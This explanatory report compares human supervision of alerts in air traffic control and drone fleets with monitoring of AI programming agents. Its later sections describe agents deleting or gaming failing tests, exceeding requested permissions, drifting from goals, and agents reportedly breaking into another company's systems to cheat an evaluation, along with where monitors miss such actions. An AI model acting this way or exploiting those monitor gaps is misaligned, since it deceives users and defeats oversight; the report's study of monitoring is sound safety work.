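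*A Human Factors Simulation of Required Navigation Performance Converging Approach Procedures* (Koros, Sollenberger and Della Rocco, 2007) is the nearest thing to a comparison with unaided operators. It tested 16 controllers on simulated approaches to San Francisco with an ordinary radar display that updated every 4.8 seconds, and it describes no automatic alert for straying aircraft. In realistic traffic, controllers took an average of 11.5 seconds from the start of a turn to notice it and 13.3 seconds to give an instruction. When they had only one aircraft to watch and a key to press, they took 7.4 seconds.

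These times seem far longer than Lind's because they start from the turn instead of the alert. Lind's times can be roughly converted to the same starting point. In Lind's simulation, an aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second from the centre of its path would need about 10 or 11 seconds to reach the zone, 700 feet away. With the fastest radar, the average controller therefore spoke about 7 or 8 seconds after a 30-degree turn began. With the slowest, the delay was about 12 or 13 seconds, close to the 13.3 seconds that Koros and colleagues found at the same radar speed.

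The airports, displays and distances differed, so this comparison cannot show that alerts are useless. But it suggests that much of the improvement in Lind's study came from faster radar, which let both software and people detect the turn sooner. More frequent position reports may therefore help a drone company more than a louder alarm would.

Alerts may matter most for occasional lapses that barely affect average performance. In rehearsals for the San Francisco study, a controller who had been working for several minutes would sometimes watch an aircraft stray and do nothing until a colleague spoke up. In the study itself, 36 aircraft entered the zone after scripted turns, and controllers ordered a breakout for all but two, both handled by the same pair of controllers. Koros and colleagues treated both cases as invalid because the straying aircraft had already turned back and the pair had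 received limited training. They also suspected that the monotony of monitoring had contributed.

For *Assessing the operational benefits of Automated Conformance Monitor for RNP-to-Final operations*, a study by the American research organisation MITRE, Chong (2012) made simulated aircraft leave their assigned routes and timed how long controllers took to correct them with different levels of alert support. This design can separate the effect of the alert from the effects of the radar and display, which comparing the Memphis and San Francisco studies cannot do.

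### Unnecessary breakouts

Alerts can also prompt people to act when they should not. An unnecessary breakout wastes fuel, delays a landing and adds radio traffic. Lind counted how often controllers ordered one after a caution about an aircraft that then stayed out of the zone. Ordinary wobble in turbulence set off some cautions, and aircraft that Lind had scripted to behave erratically set off others, for example by flying within 100 or 200 feet of the zone before turning back.

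| Runway spacing and radar update | Cause of the caution | Cautions | Unnecessary breakouts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 feet, every second | Ordinary wobble | 1,380 | 1 | 0.07% |
| 3,400 feet, every second | Erratic flying | 160 | 14 | 8.75% |
| 3,400 feet, every 2.4 seconds | Ordinary wobble | 1,170 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 3,400 feet, every 2.4 seconds | Erratic flying | 90 | 11 | 12% |
| 3,400 feet, every 4.8 seconds | Ordinary wobble | 996 | 17 | 1.7% |
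| 3,400 feet, every 4.8 seconds | Erratic flying | 448 | 5 | 1.1% |
| 4,300 feet, every 4.8 seconds | Either | 0 | 0 | None |

The first row is good evidence for letting people judge exceptions. An automatic system that ordered a breakout at every caution would have sent away 1,380 aircraft unnecessarily, while the controllers sent away only one. The controllers did much worse when an aircraft flew erratically, but nobody could have known that the aircraft would turn back. Such flying is also rare, occurring in fewer than 1 per cent of the real approaches recorded at Memphis.

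A second study put the runways 3,000 feet apart, which left 500 feet between each approach path and the zone. Ten of the controllers took part. Among 3,160 simulated aircraft, the system gave 69 red warnings about aircraft that briefly entered the zone and returned to their path. These warnings were correct by the rule, so they were nuisance alerts, not false alarms. Controllers ordered a breakout after 21 of them, or about one for every 150 aircraft. Half of the controllers said that approaches this close together could be safe with the new system, and the other half were undecided.

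### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

Lind's results give mixed support to the idea that frequent nuisance alerts make operators less responsive to real ones. With radar updates every 4.8 seconds, controllers responded in 1.6 seconds on average when the runways were 4,300 feet apart and nuisance cautions never occurred. At 3,400 feet, with many nuisance cautions, they took 4.2 seconds. Lind thinks the first group had learned to trust the alert. However, the two groups were different people, and at the wider spacing an aircraft was further off its path when the caution sounded, so the problem was easier to see. The ten controllers at 3,000 feet also had many nuisance alerts but responded in about 2.5 seconds.

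Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not checking while it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn that many alerts need no action. Misses should reduce reliance, because people learn that the alarm can stay silent when something is wrong.

Dixon and Wickens studied how people work with automatic alarms in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). In two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, people flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures. When the alarm was unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of the failures. Missed failures were associated with worse performance on the other tasks, since participants had to keep checking the gauges when they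 could not trust the alarm to sound.

Compliance and reliance are not completely separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and a set of gauges to monitor. An alarm system prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses, and it reduced reliance as well as compliance. A likely reason is that people notice every false alarm, but notice a miss only if they find the fault themselves. Designers who lower an alarm's threshold to avoid misses may therefore make performance worse by adding false alarms.

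People may also answer alarms roughly as often as the alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine in ten participants did this. If a drone pilot did the same with a monitor whose flags were false ten times out of eleven, the pilot would ignore most of the real deviations.

The best evidence against a general "cry wolf" effect comes from real air traffic control. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined recordings of 495 alerts about aircraft on possible collision courses. Forty-five per cent were false, with a range of 28 to 58 per cent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true ones or responded more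 slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

The results probably differ from those in the laboratory because controllers can look at the screen and judge an alert for themselves. A student with an unexplained alarm and a demanding second task has little to judge it by except how often the alarm has been right before. A drone pilot could be in either position. A pilot who sees the drone's track, the latest plan and nearby traffic beside the alert can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but one who receives a text message about a drone 20 kilometres away cannot.

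The controllers' alerts were also true more than half of the time. With a 20-metre threshold, the parcel drone's monitor would raise about 32 false alarms for each true one. Professionals behaved well when 45 per cent of alerts were false, but that is little evidence of how they would behave when 97 per cent are false.

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 studies and estimated that an alarm is worse than none when its reliability is below about 70 per cent. Reliability here means the share of all the alarm's judgements that are correct, including when it stays silent. Where deviations are rare, a monitor can be right 99 per cent of the time and still raise mostly false flags, so passing the 70 per cent mark gives a drone company little assurance that its monitor is useful.

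### A calculation for the two together

Suppose the trigger catches 95 per cent of real deviations and pilots act correctly on 90 per cent of those alerts. Together they correct 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, of deviations. If pilots also notice and correct 60 per cent of the deviations the trigger misses, they add 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent, for a total of 88.5 per cent. If they become complacent and notice and correct only 10 per cent of those misses, the total falls to 86 per cent.

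These rates are invented, but varying them shows which one matters most.

| Situation | Trigger catches | Pilots act correctly on alerts | Pilots catch of the trigger's misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good trigger, watchful pilots | 95% | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| Good trigger, complacent pilots | 95% | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Good trigger, pilots tired of false alarms | 95% | 70% | 60% | 69.5% |
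| Weak trigger, watchful pilots | 70% | 90% | 60% | 81% |
| Weak trigger, complacent pilots | 70% | 90% | 10% | 66% |

With a good trigger, complacency causes a loss of only 2.5 percentage points, because few deviations are left for anyone to notice. The loss is 19 points when pilots stop answering some of the alerts. A company with such a trigger should therefore make alerts believable and easy to answer before trying to keep people watching the screen. With a weak trigger, complacency causes a loss of 15 points.

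If a fleet keeps 200 drones in the air and each deviates once per 1,000 flight hours, a deviation occurs about every five hours. Watchful pilots would catch about one deviation a week that the trigger had missed, but if each pilot could watch 20 drones, ten would have to be on duty day and night. Under supervision by exception, one or two people could answer the fleet's false alarms, which would come about six times an hour. On these numbers, supervision by exception is clearly cheaper to staff. Whether the extra catch each week justifies the extra pilots depends on what the drones fly over.

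The 60 per cent may be too high, because it assumes that a deviation the trigger misses is no harder for a person to see. A pilot whose map uses the same false position as the trigger would catch almost none of these deviations, as happened on the Royal Majesty. For hazards that have no trigger, such as the unexpected crane, the first column is zero and the total is what the pilots notice unaided.

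Adding a trigger could even reduce the share of deviations that are caught and corrected. If pilots without a trigger caught and corrected 90 per cent of deviations, and then relaxed once they had one, the total would drop to 86 per cent. But few pilots are likely to sustain a 90 per cent rate over a long shift.

### Notify, ask, wait or act

So far the trigger has only alerted someone, but it could do more, and designers have long ranked the possibilities. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely used scale, which runs from 1, where a person makes every decision, to 10, where the computer does. A system can have different levels for different tasks, such as gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a route monitor might detect deviations fully automatically but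 leave the response entirely to the pilot.

The monitor's main practical options are to notify the pilot, to propose an action and wait for approval, to announce an action and carry it out unless the pilot objects, and to act at once and report afterwards.

The playground example shows how they differ. The drone is drifting towards the playground at 3 metres per second. The monitor raises its flag 12 seconds before the drone would arrive, and the alert reaches the pilot 5 seconds later. For simplicity, the response is to stop and hover, commands reach the drone instantly, and the drone needs no distance to brake.

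| Response | Where the drone stops | If the pilot does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 13 metres short of the playground if the pilot reacts in 2.8 seconds, but 28 metres past its edge at 16.3 seconds | The drone flies on |
| Ask for approval | The same, though a single key press may be quicker than choosing an action | The drone flies on |
| Act unless stopped within 5 seconds of the alert | 6 metres short | The drone stops |
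| Act at once | 36 metres short | The drone has already stopped |

A system that asks the pilot for approval before acting can look almost identical on screen to one that acts unless the pilot stops it. The difference matters when the pilot is distracted and doesn't respond. A real deviation then continues if the system needs approval, and a mistaken action goes ahead if it doesn't.

The better default depends on how often flags are true and how much harm each error does. If ten flags in eleven are false, acting by default makes sense only when ignoring a real deviation does more than ten times as much harm as acting unnecessarily. A brief hover beside a playground is easily justified, since it uses little battery and takes a few seconds. Cutting the motors over a street probably isn't. Hovering might not be justified either if the drone is moving out of a helicopter's way.

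Under the assumed rates, a trigger that acts alone catches 95 per cent of deviations, and its action must be right in about 93 per cent of those cases to match the 88.5 per cent that the trigger and watchful pilots achieve together. Engineers could plausibly reach that rate for "stop and hover" beside a playground, but probably not for a route alert that may come from an outdated plan or a valid detour.

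The options can also be used in sequence. A monitor could make the drone hover at once, which is easy to undo, and then prompt the pilot to choose whether it should resume, return or land. This gives the pilot far more than seven seconds to find the cause, but the drone makes many short stops. It suits a drone with rotors better than a fixed-wing one, which would have to circle. Any such sequence must also hand control back safely. The Malloy drone crashed after its pilot reversed an automatic mode change with the throttle too low.

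### How many vehicles one person supervises

Companies rarely define the number of vehicles per operator in the same way. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, cites The Korea Times in reporting that one person now supervises more than 20 Baemin delivery robots in Seoul, up from two or three when the service began. This figure counts the robots assigned to one operator at a time. Over the same period, remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original rate.

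Eight times two or three is 16 to 24, so if each robot makes about as many deliveries as before, an operator handles roughly as many interventions an hour as at the start. The company has used the improvement to employ fewer people per robot rather than to reduce each operator's workload. That may be a good thing, since an operator who rarely has anything to do is likely to be less alert.

The robots cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without human intervention. If assisted stretches take no longer per metre than the rest, each robot needs its operator for 0.8 per cent of the time, and the operator will be busy with one of the 19 other robots about 15 per cent of the time when a robot calls for help. But robots need help at crossings and when they are stuck, and they move slowly in both cases. If assisted stretches take five times as long per metre, the operator is busy for more than three-quarters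 of the shift. The share of distance is therefore a poor measure of workload unless the company also publishes the time.

Rojas reports that Serve Robotics has more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, and that its new navigation software cut supervisor interventions by a third in an early rollout. One supervisor could then look after one and a half times as many robots with the same workload, but the reported figure is a change in the rate of interventions, not a staffing ratio.

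In November 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Days earlier, Mickle, Metz and Lu (2023) had reported in the New York Times that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per vehicle. The ratios differ because the first covers only people ready to advise a car that requests help, while the second covers a much wider operations staff. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi business, so neither ratio describes the industry today.

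The world had about 8,000 commercial robotaxis after 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). At Cruise's old ratio of one remote assistant per 15 to 20 cars, that fleet would need 400 to 530 assistants on duty at once. Keeping one position staffed around the clock all week takes at least four full-time employees, so having one assistant on duty per 20 cars means employing about one for every five cars.

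The FAA's draft rules would limit a company delivering parcels by drone under a permit to 100 active aircraft. This cap applies to the fleet and does not specify how many drones one person may supervise.

The number of vehicles one operator can safely monitor depends on how long a vehicle can wait for help. A delivery robot stuck at a kerb can usually wait a minute, but the parcel drone near the playground has seven seconds. Suppose one pilot answers the six false alarms an hour from the fleet of 200 drones and spends two minutes on each. The pilot is then busy for 12 minutes an hour, so a real deviation has a one in five chance of arriving while the pilot is occupied. If a second pilot shares the alerts, the chance that both are busy is below 2 per cent.

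This calculation assumes that alerts arrive independently. A thunderstorm or a jammed satellite signal could push 50 drones off their routes in the same minute, and two pilots could not judge 50 alerts in seven seconds. The company has to decide beforehand what each drone will do if no pilot responds to its alert.

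## Monitoring software agents that leave their assigned task

If its operator does not respond, a software agent can usually just stop, because it works on files and programs, while a drone still has to land somewhere. But it is harder to tell that an agent has left its assigned task than that a drone has left its route. The agent's reference plan is an instruction, a list of steps or a set of permissions, and researchers have no agreed measure of distance from any of these.

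### A deleted test

Suppose an online shop takes 10 per cent off orders above £100. A test (a short program that checks another program's answers) requires an order of £120 to cost £108. The shop's software calculates £120, so the test fails. A programmer tells an agent to "fix the failing test", expecting it to correct the discount calculation. The agent deletes the test instead. All the remaining tests pass, and the agent reports that it has finished.

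The obvious measures of deviation do not work here. The agent that deletes the test seems to have strayed less if deviation is measured by the amount of change, because the deletion removes 12 lines from one file, while the proper repair might change 60 lines in three. Checking that all tests pass gives the same result for both. Counting the tests works better, because the deletion reduces the number from 200 to 199. But someone has to think of counting them, and an agent could keep the count at 200 by changing the expected price in the test to £120 instead of deleting the test.

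The instruction "Fix the failing test" is also ambiguous. It could literally mean editing the test, which would be right if the shop had ended the discount. Of the five conditions for an automatic check, an agent meets the condition about records better than a drone does, since software can log every command. Two others, a precise rule for what to flag and a full list of exceptions, are usually missing.

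The table shows how four monitors would probably handle the deletion and two related cases.

| Monitor | Deletes the test | Adds code that returns £108 for this one order | Deletes a test for a discount that the shop has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against deleting tests | Flag | No flag | Nuisance alert |
| Comparison with the plan "correct the discount calculation" | Flag | No flag, because the edit is in the expected file | Flag, unless someone has updated the plan |
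| Second model reading the record | Flag, if the record includes the deletion | Flag only if the model works out what the code is for | No flag, if the record mentions the change |
| Person asked to approve | Refusal, if the person reads the request | Approval, unless the person studies the code | Approval |

### Rules on permitted actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built *AgentSpec*, a language for writing rules that constrain agents. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to test and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. Their rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90 per cent of cases involving agents that write and run code, and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules written by a language model identified about 87 per cent of the risky code. These figures depend on the dangers considered by the rule writers, who may not have considered that an agent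 could delete a test.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, combines fixed rules with a second model in a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may always read and search files, because doing so changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because version control records those edits and lets the programmer review and reverse them. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, need the second model's approval.

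The fixed rule therefore lets the agent empty the test file with its editing tool, while the second model reviews a command to delete it, although the shop would lose the same test either way. This design is defensible for preventing serious damage, because the programmer can restore the file, but only after noticing that the test is gone.

Permissions are easier to check than instructions because software can compare the access a user requested with the access a role allows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action. The gap between the requested access and the role's access is about the closest equivalent to a cross-track error for a software agent.

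### Comparing actions with a plan

Programmers can ask Claude Code for a plan before it starts work. If the approved plan is to find the error, correct the calculation and run the tests, then deleting a test matches none of the steps and a monitor could flag it. But agents often find they need an extra step, such as installing a missing component, and a strict comparison would flag those too. If the plan itself includes "remove outdated tests", the comparison would not flag the deletion, just as it would not flag a drone that follows a badly chosen route without deviating from it.

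An agent can also drift from its goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the rates are mostly of historical interest. The method also depends on the researchers choosing goals they could score, and an instruction such as "fix the failing test" doesn't come with a score.

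Plans go out of date for agents as they do for aircraft. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code and found that 5 per cent were to change the requirements partway through and 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Keeping the plan current should be easier than in air traffic control because new instructions usually appear in the conversation, which the monitor can read, though it cannot see decisions that the programmer's colleagues make in meetings.

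### A second model as the monitor

The second model in auto mode is a classifier, a program that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes the results of the agent's searches and commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

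A fast stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, a slower stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' real work and on simulated data leaks.

| Setting | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overstepping actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
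| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses, and here too the trade-off depends on the base rate. Suppose one action in 1,000 exceeds what the user authorised. In 100,000 actions, the fast stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 bad ones and block about 8,500 harmless ones. With both stages, the classifier would catch 83 and block about 400 harmless ones. That is ten more misses and about 8,000 fewer false alarms, but about five in six blocks would still be false.

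The 17 per cent comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits overstepping that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Air traffic controllers face much the same problem when a route alert sounds.

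Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse figure from an outside test, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of risky actions across 128 scenarios where the user's permission was ambiguous. Many of the misses were file edits, which the fixed rules allow without review by the classifier. The scenarios concentrated on hard cases, so 81 per cent is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. But the test does show that the classifier's error rate can differ greatly from that of the whole system.

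The closest evidence on deleted tests comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions and an agent could pass only by cheating. Models reading the agents' work detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on simple tasks, but only 42 to 65 per cent on tasks set in larger, more realistic projects. The agents often gave plausible reasons for what they had done. Making the tests read-only would stop an agent from deleting them, but the agent could still add special code for the £120 order.

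OpenAI and Anthropic have reached different conclusions about how much of the record a monitor should read. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did significantly better when they could read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on overstepping actions when it was given the agent's messages and the results of its commands. The two tests measured different things. Whether a user authorised an action depends mainly on what the user wrote, and the agent's account of it can be misleading. But if an agent writes code with a special case for one £120 order, the purpose is hard to infer from the code, and reasoning such as "this will make the test pass" would reveal it.

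Another method uses probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity while it works rather than what it writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by deleting a failing test. Probes need little enough computation to run continuously, and because they use different evidence, they may catch some cases that a model reading the record would miss. If that model is similar to the agent, it could misread "fix the failing test" in the same way, much as the Royal Majesty's alarm relied on the same false position as its autopilot.

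### Asking a person to approve

Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code normally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. That does not prove that they are careless, because if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

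Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The fall resembles the vigilance decrement, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers missed five in six even near the start. They had none of their own work at risk in the test environment, so programmers guarding their own projects may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, though even considerable bias would not eliminate a gap of 75 percentage points.

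The results also show how much a person might add to the classifier. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5 per cent, which is worse than the complacent pilots did in the invented drone example. Blocking a command whenever either the testers or auto mode objected would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

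People seem to engage more with plans than with individual requests: Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of those rejected plans may have been matters of taste, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how often users catch a problem. But users see a plan once, before the work begins, and it describes the whole job. A programmer who reads "remove the failing test" in a plan is more likely to object than one who sees a delete command after fifty other requests that afternoon.

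Experienced users move towards supervision by exception on their own. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between user messages) that people interrupt rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic plausibly takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but an interruption shows only that the user was paying attention at that moment, and 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

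### What reaches people at OpenAI

OpenAI runs far more agents on its own research and programming than its staff could watch. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automatic layers that come before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the record, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described the reasoning behind this arrangement two months earlier. The detectors that need the least computing power run on every token a model produces and pass possible problems to slower detectors that need more. These examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The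 monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, whereas a route flag needs only a little arithmetic.

When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default for a rare and serious event. The system probably would not page anyone about a deleted test, nor should it.

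OpenAI's alert timing is better suited to reviewing an agent's actions than to preventing them. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. Auto mode checks each action before it happens, which prevents more harm, but the check cannot take into account what the agent does next.

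Staff could not read everything even with more time. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators, from the evaluation organisation METR, spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to do much of the reading and still had doubts about whether the models' accounts were accurate.

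Reports on an earlier version of OpenAI's monitor give some idea of the base rate. IT Brief UK reported that the monitor covered more than 99.9 per cent of traffic and that people saw only the interactions that appeared problematic. According to IT Brief Australia, tens of millions of runs had produced no incidents of the highest severity in real conversations, and the main practical problem was agents that bent rules because they were trying too hard to finish. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported about 1,000 moderate alerts needing human review, many of them from deliberate tests.

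An alert count of 1,000 in 20 million runs would be one in every 20,000. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of runs would have sent people 80,000 false alarms, so OpenAI must have kept its false alarm rate far lower. The alert count does not show how many violations the monitor missed as a result. The coverage figure also applied to a limited set of uses. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not applied its monitoring to all training and other runs in which models used tools. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found several weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July.

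A falling number of flags is hard to interpret for the same reason. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes this to better alignment, meaning that the model more reliably does what people intend. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor. If the monitor in the simulation relied on that reasoning, some of the fall could be misbehaviour that it missed. People could estimate how much by reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks.

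### Blocking an action and undoing it

False alarms are usually less disruptive with software agents than with vehicles. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block typically leads to one more attempt and takes none of the user's time. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would reach 20 mistaken blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions.

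Acting by default is therefore easier to justify for a software agent than for a drone. Blocking a delete command for a few seconds does so little harm that it is worthwhile even if most blocks are mistaken. Designers of agent monitors can accept a ratio of false alarms to true ones that would exhaust a drone pilot, as long as the alarms go to the agent first.

Software agents can also undo much of their work, whereas a drone cannot undo hitting a playground. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model produced this estimate from individual actions alone, without information about the wider systems around them. Irreversible actions are rare enough that a person could review each one in many settings, and Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes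 to live systems themselves.

When an agent deletes a test, the most useful check may come at the end of the job. Software could list every test that the agent removed or changed and show the list beside the message that all tests pass. The programmer would read one short list instead of fifty approval requests, and could restore the test in seconds. But if the agent was working on an online shop and had already released the new version, customers might have paid the wrong price before anyone read the list.
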